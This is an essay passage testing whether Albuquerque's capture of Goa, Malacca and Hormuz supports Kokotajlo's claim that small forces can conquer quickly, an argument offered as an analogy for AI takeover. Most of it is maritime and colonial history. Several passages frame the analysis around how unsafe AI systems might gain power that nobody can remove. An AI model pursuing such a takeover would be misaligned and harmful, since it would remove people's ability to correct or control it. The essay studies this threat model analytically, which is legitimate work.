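The lateen sail was probably not a great advantage. Its earliest firmly dated picture, according to the maritime archaeologist Whitewright, is on a second-century AD tombstone from Piraeus, near Athens. It is unknown when the sail reached the Indian Ocean. *The Lateen Sail in World History* (Campbell 1995) reviews a long dispute in which many scholars thought it had begun there. Campbell also denies that it was good for tacking. The mast gets in the way of the long yard, so the crew has to turn the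 ship away from the wind and carry the sail round the front of the mast, which is slow and dangerous. Square sails needed fewer hands and were easier to shorten in a storm.

Measured speeds point the same way. Davey (2015) cites averages that Whitewright worked out from recorded Mediterranean voyages:

| Rig | Against the wind | With a favourable wind |
|---|---|---|
| Square sail | 1.8 knots (7 voyages) | 4.4 knots (13 voyages) |
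| Lateen | 1.4 knots (8 voyages) | 4.5 knots |

The samples are small and most of the square-sailed ships in them were ancient, but they show no sign of a decisive advantage for the lateen. The Portuguese did not rely on it either. Vasco da Gama's ships had square sails on the two forward masts and a lateen only on the stern mast. Campbell concludes that "non-lateen sails were sufficient" for the European voyages.

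A weaker version of Wentworth's idea may still be true. Campbell cites an estimate that adding a lateen at the stern let a square-rigged ship point about 69 degrees from the wind instead of 80. Ignoring sideways drift, a ship gains 100 times the cosine of that angle for every 100 miles sailed, so the lateen would raise the distance gained upwind from about 17 miles to about 36. Albuquerque's ships were still limited by the seasons, and the monsoon trapped them in the river at Goa in 1510.

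### Did he win the sea by default?

The political scientist J. C. Sharman doubts that weapons gave Europeans much of an advantage in Asia before the eighteenth century. On his account, Europeans could dominate the sea because Asia's great powers cared about land and did not compete for the sea. The historian Michael Pearson had similarly argued that Gujarat's sultans and nobles measured power in land and soldiers and had little interest in maritime trade. If this explanation is right, Albuquerque faced no strong opponents at sea because the great powers did not send forces there.

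Rulers' indifference to trade is a poor explanation for Albuquerque's campaigns. Malacca and Hormuz lived on trade, and their rulers fought for it. Egypt sent a fleet to Diu. Even Bijapur, a land power, fought for more than two years to get Goa back. De Jesus reports that more recent research finds the picture of indifferent rulers too simple, since sultans often welcomed merchants and looked after them. The main thing these states lacked was a standing navy. They may have decided earlier that one was not worth paying for, but once the Portuguese had arrived, a ruler who changed his mind could not build a fleet and train its gunners in a season.

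### Experience and the king's support

Kokotajlo attributed Portuguese cunning to "more than a hundred years" of taking ports and building forts around Africa. It was slightly under a century, counting from the capture of Ceuta in Morocco in 1415. Albuquerque had fought in Morocco himself. Not all of that experience was encouraging. The Asian Review of Books' review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* (2019) describes North Africa as a "black hole" for Portuguese men and money.

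Albuquerque's record suggests that he learned more on the spot. None of his first four attempts on the five cities brought a lasting gain, but three of the last four did. At Malacca he corrected a specific mistake from one assault in the next by posting men on the streets that led to the bridge. This supports Kokotajlo's view that experience matters, but Albuquerque gained much of it through defeats that would have ruined a commander without outside support. He also had more men and authority after he became governor, so experience doesn't explain all of the improvement. Even after six years of such fighting, he arrived at Aden in 1513 without sound ladders.

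Support from home let Albuquerque survive long enough to learn. Kokotajlo likened the conquerors to non-state entities because all three conquests were "more or less completed without support from home". He made an exception for Albuquerque's reinforcements, which is more important than it seems because Albuquerque held the king's commission, commanded the king's ships and could expect another fleet from Lisbon each year. Sharman generally portrays European expansion as the work of what Asian Review of Books calls "relatively small bands of semi-private adventurers", a description that fits Cortés and Pizarro much better than Albuquerque.

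Kokotajlo's point about resources does not depend on the label. Portugal had a little over a million people, perhaps one in 400 of the world's population, and it sent only a small part of its strength east. A very small state did seize important cities on the far side of the world, but that is different from 1,500 men doing it alone. If no ships had arrived from Portugal in the autumn of 1510, Albuquerque would probably not have had enough men to attack Goa again in November.

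## Did holding ports amount to taking over the Indian Ocean?

Barnett replied that he knew much less about Albuquerque than about the Americas, but understood that Albuquerque had conquered "mostly just trading ports" and no civilizations. He added that successful military campaigns are common in history, so this one is little evidence about a future AI takeover. Later, in a summary he drafted for an AI alignment newsletter, he suggested that the absence of epidemics helps explain why Portugal got "only" ports.

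That suggestion makes Albuquerque's case count against Kokotajlo's argument. Empires fell in Mexico and Peru, where epidemics struck, but around the Indian Ocean, where they did not, the invaders took three cities and the large states survived. On this reading, Albuquerque's career roughly shows what Cortés would have achieved without smallpox.

Three cases cannot establish that epidemics made the difference. If disease had no effect and some other cause left exactly one of the three invaders with only ports, there would still be a one in three chance that he was the one without epidemics. Many other causes are possible. The Aztecs and Incas had never seen horses or guns, and each had a single ruler to capture. Cortés and Pizarro also wanted an empire, while King Manuel had asked for ports. The pattern is less clear when more cases are included. In Brazil, epidemics killed a great many people,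 but the Portuguese still advanced slowly. Disease did less damage in the Philippines than in the Americas, yet Spain gained control of territory there unusually early for Europeans in Asia, as Asian Review of Books points out. However, Spain had no large empire to fight in the Philippines.

The ports objection is stronger without the disease argument. If Albuquerque never gained irreversible control of the region, his case fails as a precedent, no matter why he won his battles.

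### How much land did Portugal hold?

Kokotajlo seems to have pictured the Portuguese holding more than ports. In his 2020 talk, he showed a map of Portuguese territory in India that he said "blew my mind". He had not realized that the Portuguese had conquered so much so quickly, though he added that all of it took many more years and that he had not looked up the details.

Albuquerque took the island of Goa, about 200 square kilometres, and a few smaller islands beside it. Gujarat ceded the coast around Bassein, north of present-day Mumbai, by treaty in 1534, and Bijapur ceded Bardez and Salcete, the districts neighbouring Goa, in 1543. Most of what is now the Indian state of Goa became Portuguese only in the second half of the eighteenth century, when the British already controlled Bengal. A map that shows all these territories together combines gains made over almost three centuries.

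Biedermann (2005), in *Portuguese Diplomacy in Asia in the Sixteenth Century*, reports that an early seventeenth-century writer complained that the king had no more than "twenty leagues of land in all Asia", a little over 100 kilometres. He was exaggerating. Thomaz (2018), in *O sistema das viagens e a rede comercial portuguesa na Ásia Oriental*, writes that the crown earned more from land than from customs around Bassein. But Bassein was the exception, and Strayer, in a world history textbook, lists only the Philippines, parts of Java and a few of the Spice Islands as places in Asia under European political control in these centuries.

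Portugal did not have enough men to hold more than ports. Charles Boxer, who wrote the standard English history of the Portuguese empire, doubted that it ever had as many as 10,000 able-bodied Portuguese men between East Africa and Macao. The number of forts grew over the sixteenth century, but De Jesus finds that the number of soldiers rose only slightly. De Jesus also finds that the Portuguese rarely campaigned inland or even considered confronting an Indian sultanate directly.

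### What did control of the sea amount to?

Albuquerque took three cities, and the only larger thing he may have taken over was the sea. An older general history, *The Portuguese Policy in the East*, describes Portugal's achievement as "not a land-empire, but the overlordship of the sea". After Albuquerque's death, the Estado da Índia, the Portuguese crown's government in Asia and East Africa, exercised this overlordship mainly through the cartaz, a pass that merchant ships had to carry.

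A shipmaster bought the pass from a Portuguese official, who wrote down the ship, its cargo and its destination. The terms usually barred him from trades the crown wanted for itself, such as pepper, and often obliged him to stop at a Portuguese port and pay duty. Patrols could seize any ship without a pass. According to Banglapedia's *Cartaz System*, a pass cost one pardao, a coin of modest value, in 1533, and the crown made little from the fee. Portuguese officials' power to decide how many ships could sail to each destination harmed Asian merchants more than the fee did.

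The strongest support for Kokotajlo in the history of the Estado is that even the Mughals put up with the Portuguese pass system. After the emperor Akbar conquered Gujarat in 1572–73, his court obtained passes for ships taking pilgrims to Mecca. Akbar ruled by far the strongest state in India, yet his court asked a few thousand foreigners for permission to sail.

But Portuguese patrols could seize only the ships they found. Merchants from Aceh, in northern Sumatra, carried pepper past the Maldives to the Red Sea, well away from the Indian coast where most of the patrols were. Albuquerque had failed to take Aden, so there was no Portuguese fort near the entrance to the Red Sea to stop them. Trade on the old spice route through Egypt to Venice shrank for a few decades and then recovered. By the 1560s Venice was again buying about as much pepper in Alexandria as it had before Vasco da Gama's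 voyage, and Boxer thought that Aceh may at times have sent as much to the Red Sea as the Portuguese took to Lisbon. According to de Jesus, Aceh also received up-to-date weapons from the Ottomans from the 1530s and used them against Portuguese Malacca.

Portugal usually took only a minority of the pepper crop. Thomaz puts the crop of the Malabar coast at about 3,000 tonnes a year. About a third of it went to Lisbon in the first half of the sixteenth century, and by around 1578 this had fallen to a quarter. Indian buyers took most of the rest, some of it from Portuguese smugglers. The largest cargo on record, 2,264 tonnes in 1517, was about three-quarters of a normal crop. Recorded clove shipments to Portugal never exceeded 13.7% of the harvest.

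Thomaz thinks it is a mistake to judge the Estado by its shipments to Lisbon, or to assume that it declined after Albuquerque died. Most of its revenue came from customs duties, which provided about 60% of the total in 1554 and kept rising until 1609. By his figures for 1607, the customs houses at Hormuz and Malacca alone brought in nearly a quarter of all revenue. Albuquerque's conquests were still bringing in money almost a century later because Asian merchants kept trading through them. The plan that Kokotajlo described, to shut everyone else out of the ocean's trade, would have destroyed this income. The crown did not even keep other Portuguese out, since Albuquerque's successor, Lopo Soares de Albergaria, opened the Asian seas to private Portuguese traders, according to *Empire, Portuguese*.

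The Portuguese also lost naval battles off China. A Ming fleet drove their ships away from Tunmen, near present-day Hong Kong, in 1521, and another defeated Martim Afonso de Melo's squadron the next year. By then, de Jesus notes, the Chinese were using copies of captured Portuguese guns. The Portuguese had worsened their position by capturing Malacca, whose sultans paid tribute to the Ming emperor and had asked him for help. The Portuguese settled at Macao in the 1550s with the permission of Chinese officials, to whom they paid rent.

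### Did the land powers fight for the ports?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, asked whether the empires ever seriously fought for these ports. If they did not, Albuquerque and his successors never faced the strength they are said to have overcome.

Vijayanagara, the large Hindu kingdom of south India, did not try to drive the Portuguese out. It wanted the warhorses that came by sea from the Persian Gulf, and it was usually at war with Bijapur, Portugal's enemy. De Jesus notes that twenty hired Portuguese arquebusiers took part in the battle at Raichur in 1520, when Vijayanagara's king defeated Bijapur. The other Portuguese there were horse dealers.

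Bijapur and Gujarat did fight in earnest. Gujarat's sultan let the Portuguese build a fort at Diu in 1535, when he needed help against the Mughals. His successors besieged it in 1538 and 1546. The second siege lasted almost eight months, and the Portuguese captain wrote that he had expected Gujaratis but "they besieged me like the French". In 1570 and 1571 Bijapur, Ahmadnagar and several smaller states attacked the Portuguese together. Portuguese writers claimed that the army outside Chaul alone had 50,000 to 100,000 men, which is certainly too many. Goa and Chaul held out, though Calicut captured the smaller fort at Chaliyam.

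The besiegers struggled mainly because they could not stop ships from bringing in men and supplies. Some Indian chronicles credit Portuguese bribery with ending the siege of Chaul. The viceroy also recruited a man who had fled Goa with a married woman and converted to Islam in Bijapur, and assigned him, among other things, to poison the city's water supply. The story of this recruit comes from the Asian Review of Books' review of *Empire of Contingency*, Jorge Flores's 2024 book on how the Portuguese dealt with the Mughals and their neighbours.

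The Mughals never made such an effort. They became neighbours of the Portuguese only late in the sixteenth century, when Mughal expansion made the meeting inevitable (summary of Flores 2015, *Nas margens do Hindustão*). In 1613 the Portuguese seized a ship belonging to the emperor Jahangir's mother, although it carried a cartaz. Jahangir stopped their trade and sent troops against their port of Daman, but the two sides made peace in 1615. In his 2024 book Flores calls the Estado an "underdog empire" that relied on spies, interpreters and envoys to survive beside a much stronger power.

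So Armstrong's doubt is justified for the largest empires but mostly wrong for the regional states. Sharman generalizes from the empires when, in the abstract of *Myths of military revolution* (2018), he explains early European expansion by local allies and, above all, by "deference to powerful non-Western polities". The Portuguese did defer to Ming China after 1522 and to the Mughals, but deference poorly describes Albuquerque's conduct at Goa. De Jesus accepts much of Sharman's argument but still concludes that the Estado was "a political and military entity of some relevance", which did not always give way to its neighbours.

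Other historians disagree about how much the Portuguese changed Asia. If Gujarat's sultans cared as little about the sea as Pearson thought, the Portuguese changed little that mattered to them. Port governors had much more at stake. Ghosh (2025), citing Pearson, notes that Malik Ayaz, the governor of Diu, drew half his income from the port's overseas trade and spent it on fortifying the city. Subrahmanyam, in *The Portuguese Empire in Asia, 1500-1700*, objects to treating Asia as static, because its states were changing too and the Portuguese had to keep adapting to them. The dispute gives Kokotajlo little help, because neither Pearson nor Subrahmanyam describes the Portuguese as rulers of the region.

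The Portuguese did not keep all their ports either. Shah Abbas of Persia took Hormuz in 1622, 107 years after Albuquerque secured it. He had a large army but needed the English East India Company's ships to attack an island a few miles from his coast. The Dutch took the Moluccas in 1605 and Malacca in 1641. No Asian state recaptured any of Albuquerque's three cities for about a century, and the first to do so had European help.

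### Goa and Malacca compared

Kokotajlo replied to Barnett, "What difference does it make whether he conquered civilizations or ports?" He argued that Albuquerque had conquered a lot while vastly outnumbered, so the size of an army is a poor guide to who will win. That is a fair point about battles, but takeover depends on what the winner controls afterwards. A ruler also decides how many men a port is worth, and Bijapur was risking only one city when its main army left Goa in 1510.

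Kokotajlo added that Malacca, at least, "was a civilization in its own right", a city-state with many more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had.

Bijapur lost a rich port, its customs duties and some of its control over the supply of horses. It kept its capital, more than 200 kilometres inland, and the land taxes that paid its army. The loss still left it more exposed to Portuguese pressure. In 1547 the Portuguese governor João de Castro used Bijapur's need for imported horses and sulphur to press it into peace, and Portuguese fleets could blockade its other ports. But Bijapur remained a major power for 176 years after Albuquerque took Goa, until the Mughals conquered it in 1686.

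At Malacca, the port was most of the state. Sultan Mahmud lived on trade and had little farmland, so when Albuquerque took the city, he lost his capital, his income and many of his merchants at once. Albuquerque therefore did bring down a government there with a small force, contrary to the claim that he toppled no state. Hormuz is a partial example, since its king kept his throne under Portuguese control, rather like Pizarro's puppet emperors in Peru.

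At Malacca a small force did take over, but it took only one city, and even there Albuquerque's success was limited. Mahmud set up a new court on the island of Bintan and harassed the city until the Portuguese destroyed his base in 1526. One of his sons founded the sultanate of Johor, which helped the Dutch besiege Malacca in 1640–41. Many Muslim merchants moved to Aceh and other ports, so the Portuguese did not gain all the trade that had made the city rich.

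### Naval advantages and later conquests

Kokotajlo answered the objection that the Portuguese held only ports by arguing that Albuquerque's advantages in technology and experience were mainly naval, so one should expect naval gains. Sri Lanka is a good test of this argument because the Portuguese did try to conquer it. *The Portuguese in Sri Lanka and South India*, Pinto's review of Biedermann's book, describes a shift from accommodating local rulers to a policy of conquest in the 1580s, after the Habsburg kings of Spain had inherited Portugal. The Portuguese gained much of the lowlands but never subdued the mountain kingdom of Kandy, which destroyed several of their armies and helped the Dutch expel them in 1658.

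Kokotajlo's explanation passes this test. But if the Portuguese lead worked only at sea, Albuquerque's case is a precedent only for regions that a navy can control, and the Portuguese navy never fully controlled the Indian Ocean.

Kokotajlo also said that later Europeans, with other advantages, conquered India, Persia and Vietnam. (Persia never became a European colony.) Barnett objected that this happened centuries later, when Europe had a large technological lead and sent "vast armadas". Kokotajlo answered that the armadas resulted from successful colonization rather than causing it. He cited the battle of Plassey in 1757, which won the British East India Company its first major territory. He guessed that the company's technological lead there was smaller than Cortés's had been, but admitted he would have to look into it further.

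He was largely right about the armadas. At Plassey, Robert Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000. He had also made a secret deal with Mir Jafar, an enemy commander who kept a large part of that army out of the fight. Bengal's taxes then paid for more soldiers, and by the 1790s the Company had more revenue than any other power in India. Sharman also has trouble accounting for this, and StrategyPage complains that he never properly explains it.

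Bengal is a better answer to the disease objection than Goa, because the Company took over a large, rich province without the help of an epidemic. But Barnett's point about time still stands. Plassey came 247 years after Albuquerque entered Goa, the Mughal empire had broken up in the meantime, and the victor was a company from a different country. Kokotajlo had claimed that small forces can conquer large regions quickly, and the conquest of Bengal came too late to be evidence that Albuquerque did so.

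### The window of opportunity

Another of Kokotajlo's arguments might address the delay. A reader had told him that Spain took far longer to control Mexico than the famous battles suggest. He replied that the "window of opportunity" for resistance is what matters. If people have no realistic chance of driving the invaders out after a certain date, they have been conquered by that date, even if the worst comes a century later. He was thinking of AI, where the window is the time people have to make it safe before unsafe systems hold too much political, social and military power for anyone to remove them.

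This is a sensible way to date a conquest, and it helps Kokotajlo with Mexico. He could also use it to argue that, in India, the window closed in 1510, when Europeans gained a base that nobody could take back, and that British rule was a delayed result. Goa fits the first half of that argument, since Portugal held it until the Indian army arrived in 1961. For Sultan Mahmud, the window had probably closed by 1526.

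Across the region as a whole, local rulers could still expel Europeans long after Albuquerque's death. Persia took Hormuz, Japan's rulers expelled the Portuguese in 1639, and the Omanis captured Mombasa in 1698. The British also started from bases, mostly with the permission of Indian rulers, and as late as 1690 an Indian ruler could probably have removed them. The East India Company had gone to war with the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb and lost. Its envoys had to beg his pardon and pay a fine, and he let the Company stay because its trade was useful to him. Indian rulers therefore lost the ability to expel the British some time after 1690, at least 175 years after Albuquerque's death. Kokotajlo described the British conquest of India as "something that took hundreds of years", in contrast to Mexico.

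The dating also depends on how far forward one looks. In *How Asia ruled the world*, a review of Sharman's book, Mikhail observes that a historian's choice of where to end the story can shape the verdict. In 1600 Portugal still held all three of Albuquerque's cities, and an observer could reasonably have thought it was too late to take them back, but by 1641 Portugal had lost two of them.
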